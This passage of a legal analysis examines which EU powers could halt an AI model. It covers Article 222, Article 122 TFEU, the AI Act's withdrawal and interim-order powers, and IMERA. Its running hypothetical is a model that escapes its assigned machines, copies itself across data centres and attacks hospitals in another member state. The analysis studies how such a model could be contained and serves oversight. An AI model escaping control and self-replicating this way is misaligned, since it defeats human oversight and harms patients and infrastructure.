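- identify useful military capabilities, with the support of the EU Military Staff
- propose ways to use the resources of EU agencies, which would include ENISA and Europol
- advise the Council on whether the existing instruments are sufficient
- produce regular situation reports

The duty to use existing instruments could matter most for a halt, because those instruments include the Commission's enforcement powers under the AI Act. Normally the Commission decides when to use those powers. After an invocation, State A could argue that the Commission must restrict the model if State A's hospitals cannot recover otherwise. The Commission could reply that it still judges which measures are necessary, but it would have to defend that judgement to 27 governments. This would probably be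 its second time defending it, because State A should have asked the Commission to act before invoking the clause.

Invoking the clause changes less about money and information. The EU has to pay for the response from existing programmes and within its annual spending limits, so State A could not count on new funds. State B could still keep the location of the copies to itself. The Decision also has no defence implications. Military specialists might help search for copies, but the Council would have to approve any defence operation separately under the treaties' foreign and security policy rules.

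### Exceptional measures

If existing instruments are not enough, Article 5(3) requires the Commission and the High Representative to make proposals to the Council "where appropriate". They can propose requesting extra military capabilities, measures to help governments respond quickly, and "exceptional measures not foreseen by existing instruments". An EU-wide order to suspend an AI model would fit that last description well.

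Cinnirella (2025), in *'Emergency Powers' of the European Union*, argues that the solidarity clause creates emergency powers at this point. On this reading, the Council can adopt exceptional measures by qualified majority unless they have defence implications, so State B could not block a suspension alone. The wording gives the argument some support, since the Council would seem to have had little reason to write "not foreseen by existing instruments" if the Commission could only propose what other laws already allowed.

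The procedure would also be fast. Cinnirella notes that the European Parliament would have little say and that the Council could deliberate in private. National parliaments would not receive the proposal for the checks they normally make on draft EU laws. This limited scrutiny is an advantage when a model is copying itself between data centres, but it is also a reason to be careful about reading a new power over private companies into one phrase.

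The main reply is that recital 12 in the Decision's preamble provides for new legal acts where necessary, but only "in accordance with the relevant provisions of the Treaties". The Council would therefore need a treaty article that allows it to suspend the model. The recital only repeats a rule that would apply anyway, because the Council cannot use its own decision to give the EU powers that the treaties do not. State A's lawyers could point out that a recital cannot override an article of the Decision, but that would not remove the limit. Cinnirella also accepts that the EU may act only within its conferred powers, even in an emergency.

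The disagreement is about whether Article 222 itself allows the EU to give orders. The article requires the EU to mobilise the instruments "at its disposal", which most naturally means instruments it already has. Konstadinides concludes in *The current state of competence in Civil Protection* that Article 222 cannot be the sole legal basis for new legislation, although it might support another article. He wrote this as evidence for a British government review before the Council adopted the Decision. The legal scholar Bruno de Witte left Article 222 out of an influential analysis of EU emergency powers. Cinnirella suggests he did so because the clause is mainly about member states supporting each other.

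The narrower reading is more convincing. Article 222 is about helping a member state, and it would be surprising if it also contained an unwritten power to close down a company's product. Article 5(3) still prompts the Commission to propose new measures when it might otherwise have waited, but the power to adopt them would have to come from elsewhere, such as Article 122 TFEU.

The Council might risk suspending the model on the basis of Article 222 alone. The company could ask the EU courts to annul the order, but the order would remain in force until they annulled or suspended it. A few weeks might be enough to find most of the copies. But a company that expected to win in court might be slow to comply, so the Council's lawyers would probably still look for a firmer legal basis.

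The order would also have to respect fundamental rights. According to Cinnirella, EU emergency measures can limit the rights in the Charter of Fundamental Rights but cannot suspend them, and the measures should end when the emergency does. The Council could more easily defend suspending one model until investigators had traced its copies than indefinitely banning the company from training models.

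### What the other governments owe

Article 222(2) requires the other member states to assist the affected state when its political authorities ask, and to coordinate with each other in the Council. Neither this provision nor the 2014 Decision sets a deadline or a minimum contribution.

In Declaration 37, attached to the Lisbon Treaty, governments stated that each member state keeps the right to choose "the most appropriate means to comply with its own solidarity obligation". A court can use the declaration to interpret a treaty article, although it is not one itself. Kukavica (2026), in *The Constitutional Contours of EU Crisis Law*, concludes that the member states' duty is much less extensive than the EU's and leaves them very broad discretion.

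The declaration assumes that governments have an obligation to help. A government may choose whether to send doctors or engineers, but sending nothing when it could help would be hard to defend.

The minimum a government must do is less clear. Fazio suggests that the declaration makes the clause an obligation of result rather than of means, so governments must achieve the result but may decide how. But Article 222 does not define the result. Fazio infers it from the EU's general aim of promoting peace, its values and the well-being of its peoples, which is too vague to settle a dispute about a data centre.

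If governments owe State A working hospitals, State B has not done enough by sending generators while the copies continue their attacks, but the generators are probably enough if governments owe only useful help. State B could also say that the other 25 governments are just as responsible for the result, which makes it hard to blame any one government for a poor response.

### Could a court enforce the duty?

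Researchers disagree about whether the duty to assist has any legal force. Bartmann and Jacobs (2026) write in *The Mutual Defence Clause in the European Union* that Article 222 creates no legal obligation. This is hard to reconcile with the article's words "shall assist", and with their own view that the mutual defence clause is binding because it is part of the treaties. They may mean only that no particular form of help is compulsory, which is much easier to accept. Kukavica treats assistance as an obligation, though a loose one.

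Konstadinides expected some governments to comply half-heartedly in practice. He proposed tying the duty to help closely to the principle of sincere cooperation in Article 4(3) of the Treaty on European Union (TEU), which would let the Court of Justice penalise governments that failed to help.

A judgment about OPAL, a pipeline in Germany that carried Russian gas from Nord Stream, has since strengthened the case for enforcement. In 2016 the Commission allowed the Russian company Gazprom to use more of the pipeline's capacity, and Poland objected that this threatened its energy security. Germany, which supported the Commission's decision, argued that energy solidarity was a political idea that courts could not apply.

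The Court of Justice rejected Germany's argument in July 2021, in case C-848/19 P. It held that the "spirit of solidarity" in the treaty's energy article creates legal duties for the EU and the member states. They must consider the interests of those their energy decisions may affect, and balance those interests if they conflict. The Commission had not properly considered Poland's interests, so its decision remained annulled.

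Article 222 also contains the phrase "in a spirit of solidarity", and the words "shall assist" make the requirement more specific. If courts can apply the phrase to gas, State A has a good argument that they can apply it to a disaster.

But State A could not necessarily use the OPAL judgment to get the copies switched off. The Court reviewed an EU institution's action, whereas State A would be complaining about a government's failure to act. The Court also accepted that EU energy policy may sometimes harm a particular member state's interests. State B could therefore study the effects on State A's hospitals, weigh them against the needs of its own patients, and decide to keep the copies running. By analogy with OPAL, a court might check whether State B had weighed these interests properly, but would probably hesitate to reweigh them itself.

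State A could also rely directly on the duty of sincere cooperation in Article 4(3) TEU, which requires the EU and its members to assist each other in carrying out tasks that flow from the treaties, and requires member states to avoid measures that could jeopardise the EU's objectives. State A might argue that State B was undermining the EU's response by leaving the source of the damage running.

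Bartmann and Jacobs object to deriving defence obligations from this principle. They argue that governments should be bound only by clearly defined duties in such a sensitive field. They are mainly concerned with neutral states and military aid, so their objection is weaker when the request is to switch off a commercial AI system. It would be stronger if State B's armed forces were using the system.

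The Commission or State A could take State B to the Court, but even a strong case might come too late, because a final judgment usually takes more than a year. The Court can order temporary measures sooner. In May 2021, about three months after Czechia brought a case against Poland, the Court ordered Poland to stop mining lignite at Turów, near the Czech border. Poland kept mining, and in September the Court imposed a penalty of €500,000 a day. The Court is thus willing to order a government to stop an activity on its own territory, but the government may refuse. Czechia, however, had relied on EU environmental law, which is much more detailed than Article 222.

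### Switching off a model as assistance

Article 222 does not list the forms a government's assistance can take. State B could therefore switch off the copies on its territory and count this as its contribution. Declaration 37 protects that choice as much as the choice to send generators. Switching off the copies might help State A's hospitals more than anything else State B could offer, and it might cost less than a month of emergency supplies.

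The solidarity clause would not give State B's ministers any new authority over the data centre. They would need an existing power under national law, or an emergency law from their parliament, to order the operator to disconnect it. The invocation might help them if the company challenged the order, because they could cite another member state's formal request as evidence that the danger was serious.

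It is much harder for State A to demand a halt. Its best argument combines the duty to assist with the idea of an obligation of result: if disconnecting the copies is the only way to stop the attacks on State A's hospitals, State B has no other effective means to choose from. If a factory in State B were leaking poison into a river that supplies State A, it would be odd for State B to send bottled water, refuse to close the valve, and call that assistance.

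The comparison also shows a weakness in the argument. State A could use environmental law against the factory and would hardly need the solidarity clause, but EU law has no equally clear rule about AI systems that cause cross-border damage. A court would have to find that rule in the word "assist", even though the governments attached a declaration to preserve their freedom of choice. State B could add that its own hospitals depend on the model, and that it should not have to endanger its patients to protect State A's.

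State A's case would be strongest if the attacks were continuing, State B could stop them with little burden to itself, and nobody else could. If the company were only training a more capable model in State B, State A would have no damage to recover from and little basis for describing a halt to the training as "assistance". A general pause in AI research would be even further from what governments agreed to in Article 222.

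### Why France chose the mutual defence clause

On 13 November 2015, terrorists killed 131 people and injured 416 in Paris, by Fazio's count. Article 222 expressly covers terrorist attacks, but four days later France invoked the mutual defence clause, Article 42(7) TEU, instead. Its defence minister, Jean-Yves Le Drian, did so at an already scheduled meeting of EU defence ministers.

Fazio gives three reasons why France chose the mutual defence clause over the solidarity clause. It involves only member states, with no formal role for the EU institutions, it does not require a unanimous Council decision, and it has no set procedure. A state can also invoke the solidarity clause without a vote, though, and unanimity is required only when the Council takes a decision with defence implications. But France wanted military support, so the unanimity requirement could well have become a problem.

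The solidarity clause would also have required France to consider itself clearly overwhelmed, which few governments would want to announce days after an attack. The clause covers assistance within the affected state, while Le Drian wanted help with French operations in Mali, the wider Sahel, Iraq and Syria.

The other governments promised France all necessary aid, and then each negotiated with it separately. Ireland assigned more people to the EU's training mission in Mali. According to Bartmann and Jacobs, Britain took part in air strikes in Syria and Germany sent a warship, but only a few countries provided active assistance. State A should probably expect a similar response, with a warm joint statement followed by contributions that suit each government's existing policy.

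The table compares the two clauses.

| | Solidarity clause | Mutual defence clause |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Terrorist attack, or natural or man-made disaster | Armed aggression on a member state's territory |
| Who must assist | The EU and the member states | The member states |
| Set procedure | Yes, for the EU's part | None |
| Standard of help | States "shall assist", by means they choose | "All the means in their power" |
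| Role of the Court of Justice | Could hear a case, though none has tested the duty | Almost none |
| Known use | None | France, 2015 |

The mutual defence clause would be of little use if the model escaped by accident, because there would be no aggressor. It is more likely to help if a hostile state used AI to attack State A's hospitals. Fazio argues that the clause covers serious cyberattacks as well as conventional ones, including some by groups that no state supports. Bartmann and Jacobs would limit it to attacks by states and other subjects of international law. France's invocation of the clause supports the broader view, but a single case is weak precedent.

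The wording of this clause looks stronger than that of Article 222, but Bartmann and Jacobs think a government could meet its obligation by sending medical supplies or food. Kukavica adds that the Court of Justice has almost no jurisdiction over this field. State A would therefore find it even harder to make State B disconnect a data centre under this clause than under Article 222.

### A clause without a record

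No member state appears to have invoked the solidarity clause by the start of December 2026. Cinnirella wrote in 2025 that none had done so. A later invocation would have required the Presidency to activate the IPCR in full, and the Council's list of activations up to October 2026 shows no sign of this. Governments did not invoke the clause even during the COVID-19 pandemic, which overwhelmed hospitals in several countries.

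Governments have had little reason to use the solidarity clause. They can get help through the Civil Protection Mechanism and ask for IPCR meetings without declaring themselves overwhelmed, and the clause offers them no extra money. State A would gain a guaranteed start to the EU's response, a firmer claim on the Commission's attention and more political pressure on State B. These advantages matter more when a Presidency or the Commission is reluctant to act than when both are already helping.

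Because of this lack of practice, the first government to invoke the clause in an AI emergency would have to argue, during the emergency, about what "exceptional measures" and "assist" mean. The Decision requires the Council to review the arrangements within 12 months of an invocation ending, so the lessons would mostly help the next country to invoke the clause.

### Parliament's proposal for stronger powers

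In November 2023, the European Parliament proposed rewriting the treaties, including Article 222. Under its draft, Parliament and the Council could declare an emergency and give the Commission "extraordinary powers" to use all necessary instruments. The new clause would replace Article 122 TFEU. According to Cinnirella, the two institutions would set the scope and duration of the powers by qualified majority, and either could withdraw them at any time by simple majority.

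Parliament and the Council might authorise the Commission to order every data centre in the EU to disconnect a particular model, a binding power that the present solidarity clause lacks. They could do so without a request from the affected state, so State B could not prevent it by keeping silent. One opposing vote in the Council would not stop it either.

Cinnirella criticises the draft because it does not define an emergency or require the crisis to be beyond a member state's control. It also does not specify what kind of legal acts the new measures would be or how they might affect fundamental rights, which would leave the courts with few standards for reviewing them. In an AI emergency, the lack of a definition would allow the institutions to act on a credible danger before anyone was hurt, but they could also close a company's business on weak evidence. Requiring them to publish the evidence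 once it was safe, and limiting the first order to a short period, would reduce that risk.

The proposal has little chance of becoming law soon. Parliament adopted it by only 291 votes to 274, and Kukavica reports that the Council ignored Parliament's calls to begin changing the treaties. Thirteen governments had already warned in a joint paper against starting that process prematurely. The EU's leaders then left treaty change out of their strategic agenda for 2024–2029. Since an ordinary treaty revision needs the agreement of every member state, State B could veto the new clause long before the Commission could use it in an emergency.

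### The Emergency Security Protocol

In her annual State of the Union speech on 16 September 2026, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen proposed a more modest measure, an Emergency Security Protocol for threats such as sabotage, cyberattacks and drone incursions. Martin (2026) reports in *EU chief wants joint response to cyberattacks, sabotage* that any member state could trigger the protocol, and all 27 governments would then meet to coordinate a response. The model is Article 4 of the North Atlantic Treaty, under which NATO members consult each other when one of them feels threatened. NATO's promise of collective defence is in Article 5.

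The protocol could solve one of State A's problems by giving it the right to call the other governments together as soon as its experts believed the report of an escape. State A would not have to show that it was overwhelmed, as the solidarity clause requires, or persuade the Presidency to activate the IPCR. This could save days if State B held the Presidency.

An accidental escape might not qualify, however. High Representative Kaja Kallas described the protocol as a way to coordinate responses to "grey zone" attacks, hostile acts short of an armed attack, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *AB Yüksek Temsilcisi Kallas, acil güvenlik protokolünün NATO'yla uyumlu olması gerektiğini söyledi*. In the first hours, State A could say it was treating the escape as a possible cyberattack because nobody knew the cause. It would be simpler to write the protocol to cover serious technological accidents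 as well.

Governments' obligations under the protocol are mostly undecided. Euronews' *EU seeks hybrid threat playbook without duplicating NATO* (2026) reported that foreign and defence ministers supported further work on it in late September, on the condition that it complement NATO. Kallas said at the time that it was too early to explain how it would work. By 1 December, the EU's own security research institute, EUISS, was still asking in *Can Europe's new Emergency Security Protocol deliver a credible response* (2026) who would prepare the possible responses, who would choose between them, and how the EU could act faster than it does now.

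Neither the Commission nor Kallas has described anything that would let governments meeting under the protocol order a halt. At most, governments would have to attend and consult each other. State B could still leave the copies running, as it could after an IPCR roundtable.

EUISS argues that the EU already has enough instruments against hybrid threats and needs to combine them better, through advance planning, shared threat assessments and graduated responses. This is reasonable for sabotage, where governments can use sanctions, police investigations and teams of experts. Advance planning would also help in an AI emergency, because governments could agree beforehand what evidence would justify asking a company for its logs, isolating a model from the internet or shutting it down. But a plan to shut down a model would work only if someone at the meeting had the legal power to carry it out.

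## Which other EU powers could order a halt?

The Commission can already require a company to take a general-purpose AI model off the EU market, and the Council could probably order a wider halt for a short time. Neither institution would need State B's agreement. Both powers are separate from the crisis arrangements, but the institutions could use them while the IPCR is active.

The Council's power is in Article 122(1) TFEU, an emergency clause about economic difficulties, and the Commission's is in the AI Act. The Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act (IMERA) gives nobody the power to stop a model, and it could make it harder for State A to act alone.

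| | Article 122(1) TFEU | AI Act | IMERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Serious economic difficulties, or arguably a risk of them | The Commission finds a restriction necessary, or sees an urgent risk and signs of a breach | A crisis that severely disrupts free movement or supply chains |
| Who decides | Council, on a Commission proposal | Commission | Council activates the emergency mode; the Commission then adopts measures |
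| Vote | Qualified majority | No Council vote | Qualified majority |
| Who is bound | Governments, companies or both, as the measure provides | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market | Mainly governments |
| Penalty | Set by the measure; court action against governments | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to €100,000, and only for firms that break a request they accepted |
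| Reaches training? | Yes, if the measure covers it | Doubtful | No |
| Reaches internal use? | Yes, if the measure covers it | Doubtful | No |
| Reaches supply to customers? | Yes | Yes | No |

### How the Council has used Article 122

Article 122(1) lets the Council adopt "measures appropriate to the economic situation", in particular if severe difficulties arise in supplying certain products, such as energy. The Commission proposes the measure and the Council adopts it by qualified majority, without a vote in the European Parliament. The 1957 version required unanimity, according to *Legal bases in Article 122 TFEU* (Mańko, 2025), a briefing by the Parliament's research service. Today, State B would need at least three allies to block a halt. But the Council can vote on a halt only if the Commission proposes one, and governments can change the proposal against the Commission's wishes only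 if they all agree.

The Council used the clause several times in 2022, after Russia cut its gas deliveries and energy prices rose sharply. In August it asked governments to reduce their gas use by 15%, and gave itself the option of making this compulsory. In October it required them to cut electricity use at peak hours by 5%. It also capped the revenue of wind, solar, nuclear and some other power producers at €180 per megawatt-hour, and imposed a levy of at least 33% on the surplus profits of oil, gas and coal companies.

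The Council took part of these companies' income because it considered this necessary in the emergency, whether or not they had broken a law. An AI company therefore could not assume that Article 122 affects only governments. However, these measures dealt with prices, profits and consumption, and none of them banned a company from supplying its product.

The freeze of Russian assets in December 2025 is a closer precedent for an AI halt. The EU had already immobilised about €210 billion belonging to Russia's central bank, but under sanctions that all 27 governments had to renew every six months, so any one of them could have released the money by refusing. On 12 December, the Council used Article 122 to ban transfers of the assets back to Russia, on the grounds that returning the money could seriously harm the EU economy. The ban passed by qualified majority, over the opposition of Hungary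 and Slovakia.

This prohibition had no fixed end date, and governments wanted it for security reasons at least as much as for economic ones. It also replaced a procedure in which each government had a veto. The Council therefore seems willing to read the clause broadly when most governments consider the danger serious. That helps State A politically, but a court might read the clause more narrowly.

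The freeze took nine days from the Commission's proposal to adoption, and the two energy measures took two to just over three weeks. An order to suspend one model could be much shorter than those texts, and ambassadors could negotiate it overnight. Even so, an Article 122 measure is unlikely in the first few hours.

### The argument for an AI halt under Article 122

The argument that Article 122(1) could support a temporary halt has five premises:

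1. The escaped model has caused severe economic difficulties in the EU, or may soon do so.
2. A halt is an economic measure, or has large enough economic consequences to count as one.
3. The EU's other powers are too slow or too narrow for this emergency.
4. A halt respects the solidarity between member states that the clause requires.
5. The halt is temporary and goes no further than the danger requires.

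If all five are true, the Council can order the halt by qualified majority. A company or government that opposed the halt could dispute each of the five.

**Economic difficulties.** If the model had disabled power grids or payment systems, few judges would doubt that the economic problem was serious. Before any damage occurred, State A would have to rely on the risk of it. Mańko cites one legal author who thinks the clause covers an economic situation that "risks becoming" problematic, and notes that the text does not mention a crisis. In 2020, the Council's lawyers took a stricter view, reading an emergency requirement into the clause and treating its example of severe shortages as a guide to how bad the situation must be.

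An escaped model that has done nothing yet is hard to compare with a gas shortage. But the Court of Justice held in the 1970s that an earlier version of the clause gave the Council wide discretion, so judges would probably not demand certainty. Logs showing the model trying to enter banks' networks might be enough, though a general worry about advanced AI would not be.

The Council's lawyers wrote in 2020 that measures under this clause must be economic in nature. A halt would have economic consequences because it would stop a commercial service, but its main purpose would be safety. Mańko also quotes the head of the Commission's legal service, who, writing privately, gave a broader reading that would include non-economic measures that "produce significant economic consequences".

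The generous reading fits the Council's practice better. In 2022 it used Article 122 as the legal basis for a permanent framework to secure vaccines and other medical supplies in a health emergency, and vaccines exist mainly to protect people's health. Even so, the Council's lawyers would have the odd task of presenting a threat to people's lives mainly as a threat to the economy.

Article 122(1) applies "without prejudice" to other procedures in the treaties. The Council's lawyers take this to mean that governments may not use the article to get around the legal bases meant for normal times. But a study for the Parliament's constitutional affairs committee concluded that the Council could use it to adopt a measure that would normally need another legal basis, if the context made this necessary.

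The AI company could reasonably object to an Article 122 halt on the grounds that the AI Act already lets the Commission take a model off the market. The Council could answer that the AI Act does not cover everything that has to stop. For example, it does not bind the data centres that host escaped copies of the model, and it mostly leaves out training. An Article 122 halt is therefore easiest to justify when it does something the AI Act cannot.

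The Council would have considerable freedom in writing such a measure. Mańko explains that acts under Article 122 rank alongside ordinary EU legislation, so a court would not annul one for departing from the AI Act. The Council could therefore suspend a training run even though the AI Act exempts research. But an Article 122 measure could not override the treaties, which reserve national security to the member states.

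Article 122(1)'s reference to solidarity requires the institutions to weigh the interests of the member states, as in the OPAL case. A halt that protected State A while ignoring patients in State B who depend on the model would be easier to challenge. The Council could give State B's hospitals a few days to switch to other software, if investigators could isolate the copies those hospitals used.

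A 30-day suspension of one model, with a new vote to extend it, would fit the clause well. The Council could not use the clause to regulate AI training permanently, and after several renewals a suspension would begin to look permanent. The Russian asset freeze might encourage governments to test this limit.

The argument is convincing for a short halt of an identified model that has begun to do serious damage, and fairly good if there is strong evidence that damage is coming. It is weak for a general pause in AI development, because the Council would have no particular emergency to end and could hardly say when the pause would no longer be necessary.

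The Council could also prepare a measure in advance. Mańko describes two permanent frameworks that the Council has adopted under Article 122, the one for medical supplies and an earlier one for emergency support. Their powers apply only after the Council activates them for an emergency. A similar framework for AI could set out who may order data centres to disconnect a model, on what evidence and for how long. If a model began copying itself, governments would then vote on whether to use a power they had already discussed, instead of having to draft a law.

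But this would weaken the best reason for leaving out the Parliament, because if there is time to write a framework before an emergency, there is also time for ordinary legislation. A law based on Article 114 TFEU would take longer to pass but would probably be safer in court.

### The challenge to SAFE

A case before the Court of Justice may soon clarify how far Article 122 extends. In May 2025, the Council used the article to create Security Action for Europe (SAFE), a programme of up to €150 billion in loans for buying defence equipment. According to the European Parliament's *Security Action for Europe (SAFE)*, the Parliament decided on 20 August 2025 to challenge the choice of legal basis, while asking the Court to keep the programme running.

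Lawyers for the Council of the European Union summarised the Parliament's two complaints in *Case before the Court of justice of the European Union* (2025). The Parliament argues that SAFE's aim and content make it industrial policy for the defence sector, so it belongs under Article 173 TFEU, where the Parliament has a say. It also argues that the Council did not properly explain why it chose Article 122.

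The case was still pending on 21 May 2026, when Eunews (2026) reported that the Commission continued to regard Article 122 as the only appropriate legal basis. No judgment seems to have followed. Chieze, in *The European Parliament's Challenge to SAFE*, places the programme between emergency solidarity and ordinary industrial policy and expects the Court to uphold it. Verfassungsblog (2025) treats SAFE as part of a trend towards using EU emergency powers without involving the Parliament, which began in the pandemic and grew stronger in the energy crisis.

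If the Council wins, an AI halt under Article 122 would be legally safer, since it would be hard to accept a years-long loan programme as an emergency measure and then reject a 30-day suspension. A halt might still be possible if the Parliament wins. The Court might object to SAFE because it pays for long-term industrial development, and that objection would have little bearing on a short order to contain an escaped model.

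The greater risk for State A is the Parliament's emphasis on a measure's aim. If the Court agreed that the aim largely decides the legal basis, an AI company could argue that a halt aims at product safety, which normally falls under Article 114. The complaint about reasons is easier to guard against. The Council's lawyers should put the evidence of economic harm into the preamble, even if they are drafting in a hurry.

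If the Court annuls SAFE, it can leave the programme's effects in place until a new law replaces it, as the Parliament has requested. According to Eunews, the Commission would then need to propose that law quickly. An AI company challenging a halt would instead ask the Court to suspend the order immediately, and judges would have to weigh its lost income against the danger of letting the model run.

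### Restricting a model under the AI Act

The AI Act gives the Commission a quicker way to act. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to investigate providers of general-purpose AI models, order corrective measures and impose fines (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The rules apply to every provider that places such a model on the EU market, wherever it is based, so they would cover the US company in the hypothetical case if it had released the model in the EU.

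*Article 93* of the Act allows the Commission, where necessary and appropriate, to "request" that a provider comply with its basic duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A restriction limits supply, and a withdrawal ends it. The Act's definition of a recall, at least for AI systems, includes disabling a product that customers already have, which matters if hospitals in State B are running the model on their own machines.

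A company that refuses a request to withdraw a model can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion. The request is therefore in effect an order to halt, although it covers only supply in the EU.

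A fine might still come too late to halt the model. The Commission must first show that the company intentionally or negligently failed to comply, and give it at least 21 days to reply to the preliminary findings. A company that believed it was weeks ahead of its competitors might keep supplying the model and contest the fine later. Most companies would probably comply, given the size of the fine and the publicity, but the Commission cannot switch off the model if one refuses.

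### Inspecting the model

The Commission may want to examine the model before it acts. According to RGPD's *Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations*, the AI Office must first consult the AI Board, and can then evaluate a model if the company's documents are not enough to show whether the company complies with the Act, or if the model may pose a systemic risk at EU level. A warning from the scientific panel can prompt an evaluation but is not required.

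Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted on 20 July 2026, evaluators can demand access to the source code, the model's weights and the infrastructure that hosts it. This access can match or exceed what the company gives its own employees. The company may have to turn off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are looking at. The Commission sets the deadline for access, and it can appoint members of the scientific panel as evaluators without a lengthy selection procedure.

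These inspection powers are strong. In the hypothetical case, access to the hosting infrastructure might help investigators find out when the model left its assigned machines and where it went. State B could also trust the evidence more if it did not come only from the company or State A.

Article 93 expressly requires an evaluation that has produced a "serious and substantiated concern" for measures to reduce a systemic risk. It does not repeat this condition for restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model. The Commission could therefore order a withdrawal without an evaluation if it already had convincing logs, although the company would surely argue that this was disproportionate.

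### Urgent orders

The July regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it formally opens a case. This is the closest power in EU law to an emergency stop for AI. The Commission can use it only when there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects, and when it finds, on a first look, that the company has infringed the Act.

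An escape would help the Commission meet both conditions. Article 55 of the Act requires providers to ensure adequate cybersecurity for models with systemic risk, and a model that has copied itself to other machines is fairly good evidence that its protection was inadequate. The company could respond that even adequate protection sometimes fails. That argument might eventually save it from a fine, but the Commission needs much less proof for an interim order.

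The power has a legal weakness. The Commission created it in a regulation meant to set out how it carries out evaluations and conducts proceedings for fines. By contrast, the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, itself gives the Commission the power to order interim measures. An AI company could argue that the Commission may not use procedural rules to give itself the power to close a business.

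The Commission could reply that urgent orders are a normal part of enforcement, and that it could ask for the same restriction under Article 93 anyway. Article 101 lists failure to comply with an Article 93 measure as grounds for a fine but does not separately mention interim orders. In an emergency, the Commission would therefore be wise to issue an interim order and an Article 93 request on the same day, so that its case did not depend entirely on the newer power.

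### Training, research and national security

The power to restrict a model applies to supplying it. According to Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*, the Act defines making a model available on the market as supplying it for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. A company that is still training a model and has no customers for it is not supplying that model.

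Under Article 2, the Act does not apply to models developed and used solely for scientific research, or to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The preamble adds that providers' duties do not apply to a model they use purely internally, if that use is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect the rights of people in the EU. A laboratory in State A could therefore run a powerful model for its own research and have a good argument that the Commission has no power to stop it.

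The argument is weaker if an earlier version of the model is already on sale, because Article 55 requires the provider to deal with risks that arise from a model's development. The Commission could evaluate the released model and then require the company to reduce the systemic risk, perhaps by suspending the training of an updated version. The argument is also weaker if the internal model has escaped and interfered with other people's computers, since its use would be hard to call purely internal. Neither point is certain enough to rely on in an emergency. OpenAI's breach of September 2026 happened during training, when the Commission's powers are weakest.

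The Act also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever uses them. If State B's army and hospitals used the same commercial model, State B could claim the exclusion for the army's system, but probably not for the version the company sells to everyone else. If the company had built a separate system only for the army, the Commission could not restrict it under the Act.

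### The first months of enforcement

Little is known about how these powers would work in an emergency. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office would continue to rely first on technical discussions with companies after 2 August, and use its formal powers if those were not enough. This approach is sensible when the problem is an incomplete safety report. In an emergency, a company could use the discussions to delay a decision, but Article 93 makes a formal dialogue optional.

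OpenAI ordered its September pause itself, about seven weeks after the powers took effect, so the pause does not show how quickly the Commission could have acted. In an earlier case, the Commission used a different law, the Digital Services Act, to open an investigation into X in January 2026 after sexually explicit manipulated images made with the company's Grok tool appeared on the platform, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

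Staffing might be a greater obstacle than the law. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the policy organisation Pour Demain found the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. In an AI emergency, the office's specialists might have to spend a single weekend examining the model and drafting an order that could withstand a court challenge, while also working for the IPCR.

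### The Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act

The European Parliament and Council adopted IMERA (*Regulation (EU) 2024/2747*) in 2024, after governments had blocked exports and closed borders during the COVID-19 pandemic. It is meant to keep goods, services and workers moving in a crisis, and has applied since 29 May 2026.

The law has two modes. Vigilance mode is for a threat that could become an internal market emergency within six months, and it mainly involves monitoring supplies. Emergency mode requires a crisis that severely disrupts free movement, or one that severely disrupts supply chains and is likely to lead governments to react in different ways. For either mode, the Commission considers the opinion of a board of national representatives before proposing activation, and the Council decides. Each activation lasts up to six months, and the Council can extend it.

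A major AI-driven cyberattack could qualify, since the preamble gives large-scale cyberattacks as an example of a crisis. The Commission and the Council need concrete and reliable evidence of an obstacle to free movement that affects at least one vital sector, so an escaped model that had not disrupted anything would not qualify. They must take into account whether the IPCR is active, as one of several indicators.

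Uneven national halts could create such an obstacle. If State A banned a model that its hospitals and factories bought from a supplier in State B, the ban would interrupt a cross-border service. The Council might then activate the emergency mode because of the ban as well as the escape.

Once the mode is active, the Commission can do surprisingly little to companies:

- It can ask for information about the production, stocks and supply of goods or services that the Council has listed as "crisis-relevant". If companies do not answer voluntarily, it can send a formal request with a deadline of up to 20 working days. A company may explain why it cannot answer, and may refuse if answering would seriously disrupt its business.
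- It can ask a company to give priority to producing certain goods. The company is free to refuse. If it accepts and then deliberately or very carelessly breaks its promise, the maximum fine is €100,000.
- It can buy goods and services on behalf of governments that ask for this.

The company in the hypothetical case would not have to reveal its logs or the location of the copies, because the information requests concern supply. The law also excludes semiconductors, so the Commission could not use it to direct the supply of AI chips. All of these powers are meant to increase supply rather than to make a company halt its activity.

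The Commission's 2022 proposal would have given it more authority, letting it require companies to prioritise certain orders without their consent. *How resilient will the Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act be?* lists this among the sharply criticised provisions that the final law replaced. Even that power would have concerned producing goods rather than stopping an activity, and governments were reluctant to accept it even for face masks and spare parts.

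IMERA allows companies to draw up voluntary crisis protocols with the Commission's help. Cloud providers and AI companies could agree in advance which of them would disconnect an escaped model, how they would confirm that the warning was genuine, and whom they would call. The protocol would apply only in the emergency mode, but it would be useful mostly as preparation, because engineers who had agreed on a procedure could also follow it before the Council had voted.

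### When free movement protects the model

IMERA restricts governments much more than companies, which could become a problem for State A. During the emergency mode, national measures must be proportionate, must not discriminate, and must end when they are no longer justified. The law also bans outright any national measure that has no time limit, treats companies differently based on the location of their registered office, or restricts cross-border services in a way that causes shortages of crisis-relevant services.

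Suppose the Council activates the mode after a cyberattack and lists cloud computing and hospital software as crisis-relevant. State A then forbids its companies to use the escaped model, which is provided as a service from State B. If the ban leaves hospitals in State A or elsewhere without software they cannot replace, the company could argue in court that the ban is unlawful under a law meant to keep supplies moving, even though State A considers the model dangerous.

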